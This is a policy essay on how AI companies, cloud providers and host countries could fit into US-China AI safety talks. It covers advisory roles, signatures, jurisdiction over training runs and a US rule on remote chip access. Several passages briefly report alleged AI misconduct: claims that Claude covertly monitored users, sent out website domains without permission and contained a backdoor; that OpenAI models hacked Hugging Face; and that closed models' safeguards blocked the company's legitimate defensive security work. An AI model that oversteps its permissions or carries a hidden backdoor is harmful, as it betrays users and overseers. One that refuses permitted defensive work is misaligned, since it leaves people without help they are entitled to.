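Protecting secrets will probably be harder for AI developers than it was for chemical plants. A chemical plant can cover a machine during an inspection because inspectors can check for sarin without learning how the machine works. An AI developer's most valuable secret may be a change to its training method that an expert could describe in two sentences. Some promises would not expose such secrets, such as a promise to give notice of a planned run of 2 × 10^26 operations, which reveals the scale of a company's plans but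 not its method. Inspections inside data centres would reveal much more, so their design will matter more. The drug companies' experience suggests that developers will judge the whole system by how carefully officials handle the first few visits.

Trade penalties worked for chemicals because most countries joined and those outside faced the loss of important markets. In AI, the two countries negotiating, the United States and China, are also the leading producers, so the rest of the world could not easily punish either of them. The United States already withholds its most advanced chips from China, which leaves it less to threaten with, although it could offer to relax some controls in return for compliance. Penalties might work better against developers in third countries that refused to join, since many of them need American chips or customers. But a ban on imports would be harder to enforce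 for published models than for CFCs, because customers can download a model from almost anywhere without it passing through customs.

The chemical industry also had plenty of time to prepare. Nineteen years passed between its first support for a ban and the start of inspections, and American companies did not have to report until three years after that. AI negotiators are unlikely to get two decades, so they should start the slow practical work before they have an agreement. The Commerce Department could ask a few developers to take part in a trial by reporting an invented training run and a mock security incident. Officials would write the notices they would send to Beijing under an agreement, and the companies would mark anything that gave away a secret. The trial would cost little and require no new law, and Congress could use the results when it drafts legislation.

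## Choosing what part companies play in the talks

A developer that helps officials rehearse a notice to Beijing advises its own government and never meets the other side. Companies can also be much more directly involved, from sitting behind the negotiators to signing the final text. Since 2023, AI developers have tried most of these roles, usually because a host invited them. It is hard to find a case where a government first worked out what it needed from them.

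### Advice before the talks

Consulting companies at home commits a government to less than the other options do. Kimmel, a former US diplomat who researched the AI dialogue at the research centre GovAI, argued for it in the newsletter ChinaTalk shortly before the September 2026 summit. After the May summit, Washington had asked for public comments on its planned trade board with China. Kimmel wanted it to do the same for AI, asking what safety work will fail without the other government's involvement and which practices companies already support that both governments might endorse.

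A public call for submissions costs little, and small developers can answer it as well as large ones. The United Nations received more than 1,500 written submissions before its July 2026 dialogue on AI in Geneva, and they showed a difference in priorities that officials would have missed by consulting only each other. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank building up countries' own AI capacity first, while most others put safety first.

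But Chinese officials can also read public comments, and no developer will use them to explain how its safeguards fail. American trade law offers a more private way to consult companies. Under the Trade Act of 1974, industry advisers with security clearances read draft texts while negotiators can still change them. The AI dialogue already runs under a trade mechanism, so the officials involved probably know the system. The system's weakness is that companies and trade associations dominate it. The Washington Post found in 2014 that they supplied about 85 per cent of the advisers.

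### Engineers beside the negotiators

Company experts could also advise a delegation during the talks. In the Carnegie Endowment commentary *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) argues that the US government should work closely with frontier developers because they know their products best. Singer hopes the two sides will compare how they test models for extreme risks, but thinks neither should explain how it tries to make models disclose sensitive data, or share specialist biology that could make a model more dangerous. Someone who designs the tests would probably notice when a harmless-sounding answer reveals this kind of information, which an official might miss.

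Kimmel makes a similar case because much of the expertise is in laboratories, universities and safety organisations, and both governments are still recruiting. Singer's condition is that officials stay aware of companies' own interests, and Kimmel's is that governments still make the decisions.

Technical expertise did not make the 2024 Geneva talks succeed. Singer, like MacCarthy and Schonander, describes American technical experts facing Chinese foreign policy officials who preferred to discuss trade and export controls. This contrast may be overstated, since the White House (2024) listed China's science and industry ministries and its internet regulator among the participants. In any case, more engineers on the American side would not have helped much if the Chinese side had come to talk about chips.

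MacCarthy and Schonander want the experts to come from government agencies. A government short of experts could borrow company staff, as American delegations to telecommunications conferences have done for decades. In 1982 Congress exempted some of these private delegates from conflict-of-interest law, provided the secretary of state certified that no government employee on the delegation was as well qualified. For AI, that exemption would be dangerously easy to obtain, because on many questions the best-qualified person works for a developer.

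Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI and national security proposes a reserve of private-sector talent, which could supply advisers who answer to the government while they serve. If they sat in on the talks, they would still return to their employers knowing what worries Chinese officials. It would be safer to keep them on call in a nearby room. An engineer there could still explain what 45 days of testing would reveal without knowing how many days the American side would accept.

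### Executives as speakers and guests

France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and Salesforce to the G7 summit at Évian in June 2026, where they discussed regulation and infrastructure with the leaders over a working lunch. Tanner and colleagues call the invitation unprecedented. The leaders adopted nine declarations, but none mentioned the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's own framework for developers to report on their safety practices.

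Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, used the occasion to promote an international forum. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) describes the version published in the Financial Times two weeks later. The United States would lead the forum, which would set standards, assess risks, restrain laboratories from racing unsafely, and make AI available to countries and companies that follow the rules. OpenAI sells AI, so the forum would bring it customers as well as supervision. This doesn't rule out the idea, since the International Atomic Energy Agency, one of Altman's models for the forum, also combines inspections with help for civilian nuclear programmes. Amodei prefers a body closer to the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground aircraft.

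Jack Clark of Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council in 2023, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, did so in 2024. In 2025 the outside experts were two academics, Yoshua Bengio and Yejin Choi, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*. On 23 September 2026 France, which held the Council's presidency, invited chief executives.

Altman asked governments for common standards to measure models' capabilities and risks. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he also wanted a fast system for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels for sharing new vulnerabilities with governments and the operators of critical infrastructure. Amodei proposed that governments start with narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make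 biological weapons. They would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and finally a global alert system.

The CEOs of OpenAI and Anthropic both said that companies should not make the biggest decisions alone, and both promised to slow down if safety required it. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) noted that each company had released new models within the previous week. The releases did not break the promise, because each company had presumably judged its own model safe. But governments have little reason to rely on such a promise when the company that made it also decides whether safety requires slowing down.

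Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models, disagreed in front of them. OpenAI's models had hacked his company that summer. According to Roytburg, Delangue told the Council that his staff tried to defend the company with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open Chinese one. He thought the greater danger was that a few companies and countries would control AI. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company had no speaker there, disagreed with Altman and Amodei in an NBC News interview that week.

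Governments also disagreed. Xinhua's Chinese-language report quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as saying that rapid progress was no reason to pause. Russia's deputy ambassador wanted the dialogue to remain between governments.

A public Security Council session like this one is useful because it puts each executive's requests on the record and lets a rival contradict them within the hour. It also gives a company unusual influence over the agenda. *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Amodei told the Council the risks were too serious to leave only to economic or technology ministries. Two days earlier, the US treasury secretary, who heads an economic ministry, had praised his own AI talks with China.

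A state dinner has none of those advantages, and nobody publishes a transcript of what is said there. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reports that Altman, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Tim Cook of Apple were all expected at Trump's dinner for Xi on 24 September. Huang and Cook had also joined the Beijing trip in May. Washington had by then cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each, or up to about 750,000 in all, but Chinese customs was still blocking them in September. Huang therefore had a large order to discuss with either president.

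### Unofficial talks

Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere met Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Financial Times revealed the meetings the following January. Diplomats call such unofficial talks between experts, company staff or former officials of different countries a Track 2 dialogue. The organisers briefed the White House and British and Chinese officials beforehand, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*.

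People at such meetings can propose an idea without committing their governments, which can disown it if it goes badly. The participants discussed the risks of AI and encouraged investment in safety research. One of them told the Financial Times that international standards would be impossible without agreement among "this group of actors". That was optimistic, because the Chinese companies that would have to follow the standards were absent. Tsinghua University and state institutions sent people, but ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not, according to Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*.

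Unofficial talks can also produce evidence. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place American seismometers near the main Soviet nuclear test site, while the two governments were still arguing about whether they could verify a test ban. An American developer and a Chinese institute could do something similar by running the same safety tests on a published model. Neither would have to reveal secrets, and their governments would learn whether both sides get the same results.

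Holding unofficial dialogues is easier than getting their results to officials in a form they can use. Kimmel reports that the Beijing-based group Concordia AI counts 12 such dialogues between China and Western countries. Kimmel asked seven former American officials with experience of China talks and six participants in unofficial AI dialogues to rate twelve possible topics. Both groups thought cooperation valuable, but the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk and using AI to fix flaws in open-source software. The other group was more hopeful about almost every topic. Thirteen people from one diplomat's network are weak evidence, but the difference is plausible because the former officials had seen agreements fail.

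One remedy is to include serving officials in the talks, an arrangement called Track 1.5. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) reports that on 25 August 2026, Chinese agencies and think tanks met in Beijing with an American group that included the Asia Society. AI was on the agenda, and the official dialogue began less than a month later.

### Agreements between companies

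Companies can also deal with each other directly. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 and published the results. That year, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body the two companies founded with Google and Microsoft, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. Engineers can tell other companies about a new jailbreak the day they find it, without waiting for diplomats.

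Such cooperation between American and Chinese organisations is rare. Anthropic shared Mythos with about 150 organisations in 15 countries. None was Chinese, and MacCarthy and Schonander report that Amodei turned down a Chinese think tank's request for access. Published research is easier to share. According to Singer, Clark said that Shanghai AI Lab's own tests for extreme risks had given results similar to Anthropic's.

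An agreement to slow down would also face a legal problem at home. If the leading American developers agreed to hold every new model back for 45 days, they would be competitors agreeing to limit what they sell, which antitrust law disfavours even when the motive is safety. Pachocki's proposal for common limits could face the same problem. Another provision of the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, might help. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. Federal officials used it to coordinate medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic. Officials would have to supervise the developers' discussions closely, because a meeting about release dates could easily turn into one about prices.

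### Signing beside governments

On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the call promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. It sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. France had used the format before, in a 2018 call on cybersecurity that hundreds of companies eventually joined.

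A company that has signed a text cannot easily say later that nobody asked it. France and Canada also got leading American developers to sign, though they could not get the US government to join. But a company could claim to have kept its word even if it never found outside testing "appropriate". Nor does a company's signature make the text a treaty with it. In 1952 the International Court of Justice rejected Britain's argument that an oil company's concession from Iran was also a treaty between the two governments, even though the League of Nations had helped to bring the concession about.

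Joint signature would be worse in a US-China agreement. Suppose the two governments, Anthropic and Moonshot all signed the promise to test new models for 45 days, and Moonshot released one on day 31. Beijing could say that the broken promise was Moonshot's, and Washington could do the same if Anthropic released a model early. Negotiators would have spent months deciding what each government owes, and joint signature would let both governments blame a company for a breach.

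A better arrangement is for governments to sign the agreement and companies to give separate written undertakings. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu, signed their own safety commitments while governments issued a declaration. For a binding agreement, each company should give its undertaking to its own government, preferably in a form that the country's courts can enforce.

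### How Anthropic became an issue between governments

A company can affect the talks without having a role in them. On 30 August 2026, while officials were preparing the US-China AI dialogue, Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, published a post titled "Anthropic Has Contracted the American Disease". The account often signals official thinking, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026).

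The post said that before any "substantive" discussion, the United States would have to prove that its AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules, and both sides would have to agree on how to distinguish real security threats from ordinary technological competition. The post accused Claude of covert monitoring and of sending out website domains without permission. It presented American proposals for control as an attempt to make China accept an order "partly defined by American companies".

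Beijing's complaints about Anthropic had built up for months. The company had barred Chinese-controlled companies from its services in 2025 and had accused Alibaba of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to access Claude. On 14 May 2026, the day Xi welcomed Trump to Beijing, Anthropic published a paper urging Washington to do more to slow Chinese AI. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) called the timing inexplicable. Chinese officials also feared that someone would use Mythos against their country, and asked why China could not have it for normal purposes. According to CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, China's national vulnerability database then reported what it called a backdoor in Claude, and Alibaba banned the model internally.

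Anthropic made some choices on its own that a government would normally consider carefully before a summit, such as who gets a powerful tool for finding software flaws. It made some of them before Washington had any rule on the subject, but Beijing still treated them as American policy.

Beijing did not insist on its terms. The first dialogue took place three weeks later, although Congress had passed no audit rules. The post may have been a bargaining position, or a way to explain the talks to a domestic audience. The demand was not absurd, because it amounted to asking whether the United States can control its companies. American officials could have answered more convincingly with a statute.

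The episode is a good reason not to seat any one developer beside the negotiators. Anthropic's staff may know more than anyone about what Mythos can do, but having them there would have let the Chinese side spend the first day talking about Claude. Amodei's essay two weeks later would have made this worse, since it warned that a "Chinese lead in AI would pose grave danger" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). An official adviser should not publish their own foreign policy views while advising.

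### What companies want from the talks

Developers lobby for rules that suit them, and their private requests can differ from their public ones. In 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman toured the world to argue for AI regulation. The year before, OpenAI had urged EU officials not to treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default under the AI Act, according to documents that Time magazine obtained. Later drafts of the law included some of the changes it sought. OpenAI had a reasonable argument, since most uses of such models are harmless, but officials who heard only the speeches would have misjudged what the company wanted.

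Rules can also favour the firms that help to write them. If an agreement required every developer it covers to spend $5 million a year on testing and audits, that would be 0.01 per cent of revenue for a company with $50 billion and 10 per cent for one with $50 million, which might give up. Roytburg observes that a few well-funded companies can most easily manage extensive testing, verification and a coordinated pace. Delangue's objection serves his own interest too, because his business depends on open models.

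The sharpest conflict is over chips. Nvidia wants to sell them to China, while Anthropic wants Washington to keep restricting those sales. Both companies say their position is good for American security, and both would benefit commercially, Nvidia from the sales and Anthropic from weaker Chinese competitors. The American government also has a financial interest. When Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, he said the government would take a quarter of the proceeds.

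The companies' technical claims may still be true, but officials need ways to test them. The simplest is disclosure, so advisers should declare their shares, their employer's business in China and any funding their organisation receives from developers. Think tanks should do the same, because companies fund much of the outside expertise. Tanner and colleagues, for example, disclose that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft give money to Brookings, their publisher.

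Inviting rival companies helps because they have a reason to expose each other's exaggerations. If one says that 30 days is long enough to test whether a model can help with biological weapons, a competitor that takes 60 can explain what the shorter test misses. But large developers share some interests, so the group should also include a small developer, a publisher of open models and a business that buys AI.

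Independent scientists can check claims that all the companies share. Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the UN Security Council that companies admit catastrophic risks "yet offer no convincing technical solutions" (Bengio, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). He called for licensing, which had not been among Altman's or Amodei's main requests. But scientists have interests too. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he asked governments to promote such technology. The UN panel's rule of presenting evidence without making policy recommendations is a sensible response to this problem.

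The most important safeguard is that officials make the decisions and can explain them. They should record what each company asked for and why they accepted or refused it. Guidelines under the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty go further, calling on governments to limit contact with cigarette makers to what is strictly necessary. Governments can regulate cigarettes without the manufacturers' help. Applying the same limit to AI companies would be a mistake at present, because governments cannot yet test a frontier model properly without help from its developer.

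### Who speaks for China's developers

China tends to send institutes to international talks. Tsinghua attended the Geneva meetings in 2023. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry, launched an international initiative on model evaluation in July 2026. The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab publishes safety tests. These institutes know a lot about AI risk, but they don't decide when DeepSeek or Moonshot releases a model.

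In September, DeepSeek and Moonshot seemed about to speak for themselves at the UN Security Council. Zhang (2026), in *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*, cited a Reuters report that they would brief the Council, and quoted Chinese experts who welcomed it. Xinhua's Chinese-language account of the session names four invited speakers, Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Delangue, but neither Chinese company. It is unclear whether the two companies declined, withdrew or only listened.

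Chinese executives have reason to be careful. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised financial regulators in a speech, and days later the regulators halted the share sale of Ant, his payments company. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, and that those who went had to report their plans and brief officials when they returned. Anything a Chinese developer learned at such a meeting would therefore probably reach the government.

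Still, a DeepSeek researcher warned at a state-organised conference in November 2025 that AI could take over most human work within twenty years. In a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues, participants thought that Chinese companies talk about superintelligence much as American ones do, while official policy concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. So a Chinese engineer may speak frankly about long-term risks, but is much less likely to tell foreigners that a regulator's tests are weak.

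American companies also have to consider their government's reaction. Judge Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and Trump's June memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly restrict how the government uses their products. An American adviser might therefore soften an inconvenient opinion. The difference is that Anthropic was able to challenge its punishment in court, where it partly won.

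Negotiators should not insist on equal numbers of companies, since a Chinese company that Beijing told to attend may add less than a good institute. It would be more useful to ask for things that don't depend on candour, such as a test that the other side can rerun.

### Matching the part to the job

Fact-finding should include as many companies as possible. Officials deciding what counts as a serious incident need examples from developers, rivals and victims, and Hugging Face would be at least as useful a source as OpenAI. Public comments, invited speeches and unofficial dialogues all suit this stage, because a bad suggestion does little harm unless it is written into a treaty.

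The drafting group should be much smaller. Cleared advisers from several companies can read particular clauses and identify what would go wrong, and independent scientists can check their answers. No company should see a clause before its competitors do or learn its government's fallback position. Company staff can stay on call during the talks, but government officials should do the negotiating.

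Only governments should sign the agreement, since only they can answer for its promises. Company leaders such as Altman and Amodei can attend the signing if that helps. They should sign separate commitments to the US government, and Chinese developers should do the same with the Chinese government.

Companies have the largest part in carrying out the agreement, whether or not they helped write it. They run the tests, hold back the models and are the first to notice incidents. Each company needs a named person who must report incidents to the government by a set deadline. Congress should put both requirements in law, but the Treasury could start sooner by asking the five developers that already let CAISI test their models to promise in writing to report a serious incident within 24 hours. American officials should find out whether any of the five refuses before they promise to warn Beijing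 of incidents.

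## Accounting for cloud providers, foreign data centres and published models

A developer that promises to report its training runs usually carries them out on somebody else's computers. A cloud company may own the servers, Nvidia may have designed the chips, and the building may be in a country that has no part in the talks. A government can use these suppliers to monitor or stop a developer. But some of them answer to other governments, so an agreement between the United States and China has to settle who is responsible for a training run in Malaysia or Abu Dhabi.

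### Where frontier models run

Until January 2025, Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. By the end of that year, OpenAI had committed to buy $250 billion of computing from Microsoft and $38 billion from Amazon, and Oracle was running a huge site for it in Texas. The Emirati company G42 had also agreed to build a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and Oracle to operate.

Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, mostly in data centres that other companies own. Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell its Claude models through their clouds, so a bank in Frankfurt can use Claude without signing anything with Anthropic. A promise to hold back or withdraw a model therefore has to cover the resellers too.

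American law keeps Nvidia's most advanced chips out of China, so Chinese developers rent them in foreign data centres, mostly in Southeast Asia. AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) calls this a "crucial workaround" for training the best models. The British cloud company Nscale has about $3 billion of leasing deals with Chinese customers, according to a Financial Times report summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026). Under one deal, Tencent is to use 6,000 Nvidia GB300 chips in Indonesia.

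The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15 per cent, according to the UN panel's figures cited by Tanner and colleagues. Other countries have only about 10 per cent, but an agreement that ignored them would miss much of what Chinese developers do.

### Three claims to the same computers

A state's legal authority is strongest within its own territory. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may pass laws about conduct abroad but may not use its power inside another country without permission. Indonesian officials can therefore enter a data centre in Indonesia, but Chinese or British officials need Indonesia's consent.

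States also claim authority over their own companies abroad. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, requires a US provider that receives a warrant to hand over data it controls, even if the data is on a server in Ireland. A company's nationality can be hard to determine, though, because it can be registered in one country, have its headquarters in a second and belong to a parent company in a third.

The third claim rests on control of the technology. American export rules apply to American chips anywhere in the world and to many chips that foreign factories make with American tools. China made a similar claim in October 2025, when it announced that foreign goods containing as little as 0.1 per cent Chinese rare earths by value would need a Chinese licence. It suspended the rule a month later as part of the trade truce.

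These claims can conflict. In June 1982 President Reagan tried to stop a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe by banning American companies' foreign subsidiaries, and foreign firms that used American technology under licence, from supplying it. France ordered the French subsidiary of Dresser, a Texan company, to deliver its compressors anyway. The US government punished the subsidiary, but other European governments backed their firms too, and Reagan dropped the ban in November.

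France prevailed in that dispute because the factory was on its territory, where its government could give orders and Washington could not. The United States has more leverage with AI because data centres need new chips every few years, and an operator that defies Washington may not get them.

### One training run in three countries

Suppose a developer from state A trains a model on a cloud owned by a company from state B, in a data centre in state C. (Tencent has a similar arrangement in Indonesia, where the cloud company is British.) The chips come from state D. The run uses 2 × 10^25 operations, and nobody reports it. The table shows what each state could have done, and which state would be in breach if it had promised that every run under its authority would be reported.

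| Basis of authority | Who can stop the run | Who can inspect it | Whose promise is broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | C, by ordering the site to shut down | C, at the site | C's |
| Nationality of the developer | A, by ordering the developer to stop | A, through staff and records at home | A's |
| Nationality of the cloud company | B, by ordering it to cut off the customer | B, through billing and usage records | B's |
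| Control of the technology | D, indirectly, by threatening to withhold more chips | D, if it made inspection a condition of the export licence | D's |

If A and D are China and the United States, and their agreement covers only runs on their own soil, neither has broken it. Indonesia hasn't either, because it promised nothing. The strictest draft of the training-run promise discussed earlier has this loophole because it applies to runs "in either country". A Chinese developer could avoid it by training in Indonesia, and OpenAI could do the same in Abu Dhabi.

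A better text would cover every training run in a party's territory and every run by a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent there, wherever the computers are. Some runs would then be reported twice, but that is a minor drawback. The developer's home state should have the main duty to report, because the developer is the first to know about a run and its home government can punish it for hiding one. A limit on training would be harder to divide between states than a duty to report, since one state might permit a run that another has forbidden. In that case, the stricter order should probably prevail.

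### What a cloud provider can see and stop

In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The Guardian had reported that the unit was keeping intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said the company had not looked at the customer's content because its privacy commitments did not allow it to. It had relied on the Guardian's reporting and on business records, such as how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands.

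A cloud provider that rents chips to an AI developer knows who pays, how many chips the developer rents and for how long, and it can switch them off within minutes. It usually can't read the developer's files, and from the bill alone it can't tell whether 2,500 chips are training a new model or running an existing one. Switching off the chips doesn't destroy the work, because developers save copies of a model throughout training. A developer that still has those copies can resume training elsewhere.

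Knowing who pays for chips may not reveal who is using them. The Singapore cloud company Megaspeed has faced suspicions that it helped Chinese customers get restricted Nvidia chips, though it denies diverting any to China. A developer could also divide its work among several providers, so that none of them would see a customer large enough to be training a frontier model. This would slow the training, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but a company trying to hide its work might accept the delay. Some developers are also their own cloud providers, as Google is when it trains Gemini on its own chips in its own data centres.

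Contracts limit what a cloud provider may do with information about its customers. A developer that has paid for years of guaranteed capacity can sue if the provider cuts it off on a suspicion, and most such contracts have confidentiality clauses. Providers are also reluctant to report their best customers, and some own shares in them. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what cloud companies may tell the government about customers without a legal order. European data protection law is probably less of an obstacle, since it protects information about people rather than counts of rented chips.

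In June 2026 two members of Congress introduced a Cloud Security Act that would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). This would help honest providers, but an international commitment would need mandatory reporting. In January 2024 Biden's Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities and report when those customers trained powerful models. Biden left office before the department finished the rule.

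A law to carry out an AI agreement could revive that proposal and extend it to domestic customers. It should require providers to report anyone who rents enough chips for a notifiable run, and protect providers from lawsuits over those reports. Officials could then compare the provider's report with the developer's instead of relying on either alone.

### The American rule on rented chips

The United States did not control this kind of rental until November 2026. The Commerce Department's old opinion, the same one that cast doubt on the June order against Anthropic, was that remote use is not an export. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that this opinion also covered rented computing power. A Chinese company that could not import a chip could therefore legally use the same chip in Malaysia.

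The new rule, which took effect on 19 November, leaves most of the old opinion in place and instead controls the supply of chips for remote access. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that will provide a "significant volume" of computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. An operator that already has the chips needs a licence if it later takes on such customers. Operators that were serving them before the rule have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

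Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 of them. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, 760 H100s would need more than a year to perform 10^25 operations. The threshold is therefore low enough to cover any rental on which a company could train a frontier model in reasonable time. The rule also adds together data centres that work as one, so an operator cannot avoid it by spreading a customer's computing over several buildings.

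The rule has a firmer legal basis than the June order against Anthropic, but it still stretches the law, and Morrison Foerster describes some of the bureau's statements about past rentals as "contestable". US officials also can't simply enter an Indonesian data centre to check who is using it, and their main threat is to refuse the operator more chips. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the House passed a bill, by 369 votes to 22, to give the Commerce Department direct authority over remote access. The bill was still waiting for the Senate in November.

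The most useful part of the rule for arms control may be that data centres must now investigate who owns and controls their customers, which is much of what they would need to do under an agreement to report training runs. But the rule covers only customers from China and the other listed countries. Beijing would be unlikely to accept a system that reported Tencent's activity in Indonesia to Washington but did not cover OpenAI's in Abu Dhabi.

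### Host countries and allies

Host countries have their own reasons to care. Satariano and Wu (2026) report in *O país improvável que virou um polo da corrida global da IA* ("The Unlikely Country That Became a Hub of the Global AI Race") that American and Chinese companies are spending billions of dollars on data centres in Malaysia and straining local resources. Malaysia wants business from both. Since July 2025 it has required permits for anyone re-exporting American AI chips, partly to show Washington that it isn't a smuggling route.

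The November rule gave Malaysia less than it might have hoped for, because it also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the required reports are filed, so Amazon can equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor can. The bureau also warned that countries that "tolerate evasion" could face import restrictions or a lower status in the export control system. These governments are therefore already helping to carry out an American policy they had no part in choosing.

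Countries that host foreign data centres could do a good deal to help or obstruct a US-China agreement. If the two governments wanted to inspect a training run in Malaysia, Malaysia would have to let them in. The INF Treaty offers a precedent. Many of the American missiles it covered were in Western Europe, and Soviet inspectors needed access to the bases. Three days after signing the treaty in December 1987, the United States signed a separate agreement with Belgium, Britain, Italy, the Netherlands and West Germany that allowed the inspections. An AI agreement could have a similar annex for host countries, which would probably ask for something in return, such as easier chip licences or early warning of incidents.

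European governments worry instead about depending on models and clouds that Washington can cut off. European providers hold only about 15 per cent of their own cloud market. The worry predates June 2026, but it became much less hypothetical that month, when the order against Anthropic's models left European customers without them for 18 days. Cameron Kerry, one of Tanner's co-authors, wrote that the embargo "scorches" the administration's hopes of exporting American AI.

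Even so, the European Union, Germany and the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on chip and AI supply chains, around a summit on 25 and 26 June, while Fable 5 was still switched off. They may have decided that they would have more influence as members. The Netherlands at least has bargaining power, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

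A bilateral deal could affect Europeans without giving them a say. If it delayed a model's release by 45 days, they would have to wait too. Under the incident channel, Washington might tell Beijing about a flaw in a model that thousands of European companies use before it tells Paris or Berlin. The two governments could avoid much of the resentment this would cause by promising to pass each warning to every country where the model is on sale, unless doing so would help an attacker. The EU could also act alone to some extent, since its AI Act covers any general-purpose model that a company offers there, wherever it was trained.

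### Chips in the bargaining

At the September talks, Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the AI dialogue excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, notes that these controls are what Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen.

Two months later, on 16 November, Washington announced the remote access rule, just as Trump set off for China. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). The Treasury also leads the AI dialogue, so Chinese officials were being asked to trust the department that had just restricted their companies. According to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026), Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun condemned the rule the next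 day, and Beijing promised to take any necessary countermeasures.

Domestic politics explains the timing at least as much as negotiating tactics do, though Reuters observes that Trump often makes such threats before meetings with Beijing. Lutnick was already under pressure over smuggled chips. Chinese companies expected a rule and were rushing to reserve foreign computing before it appeared.

The Shenzhen meeting went ahead anyway, and the two leaders agreed on human involvement in military decisions. This is some evidence that a modest AI promise can survive a dispute over chips, though one that required larger concessions might not. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) predicted that the curbs would test the détente, and China can still retaliate through its control of critical minerals.

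The rule may also slow Chinese AI far more than anything on the dialogue's agenda. Moonshot has warned that losing foreign computing could stretch the time between its major releases from six months to more than a year, AsiaOne reports, and Z.AI is already behind schedule. A promise to test each model for 45 days would cause a much shorter delay. Washington therefore has something valuable to trade. The bureau will judge licence applications case by case, so it could allow a Chinese developer to rent chips in Malaysia if the developer reports large training runs and tests its models before release.

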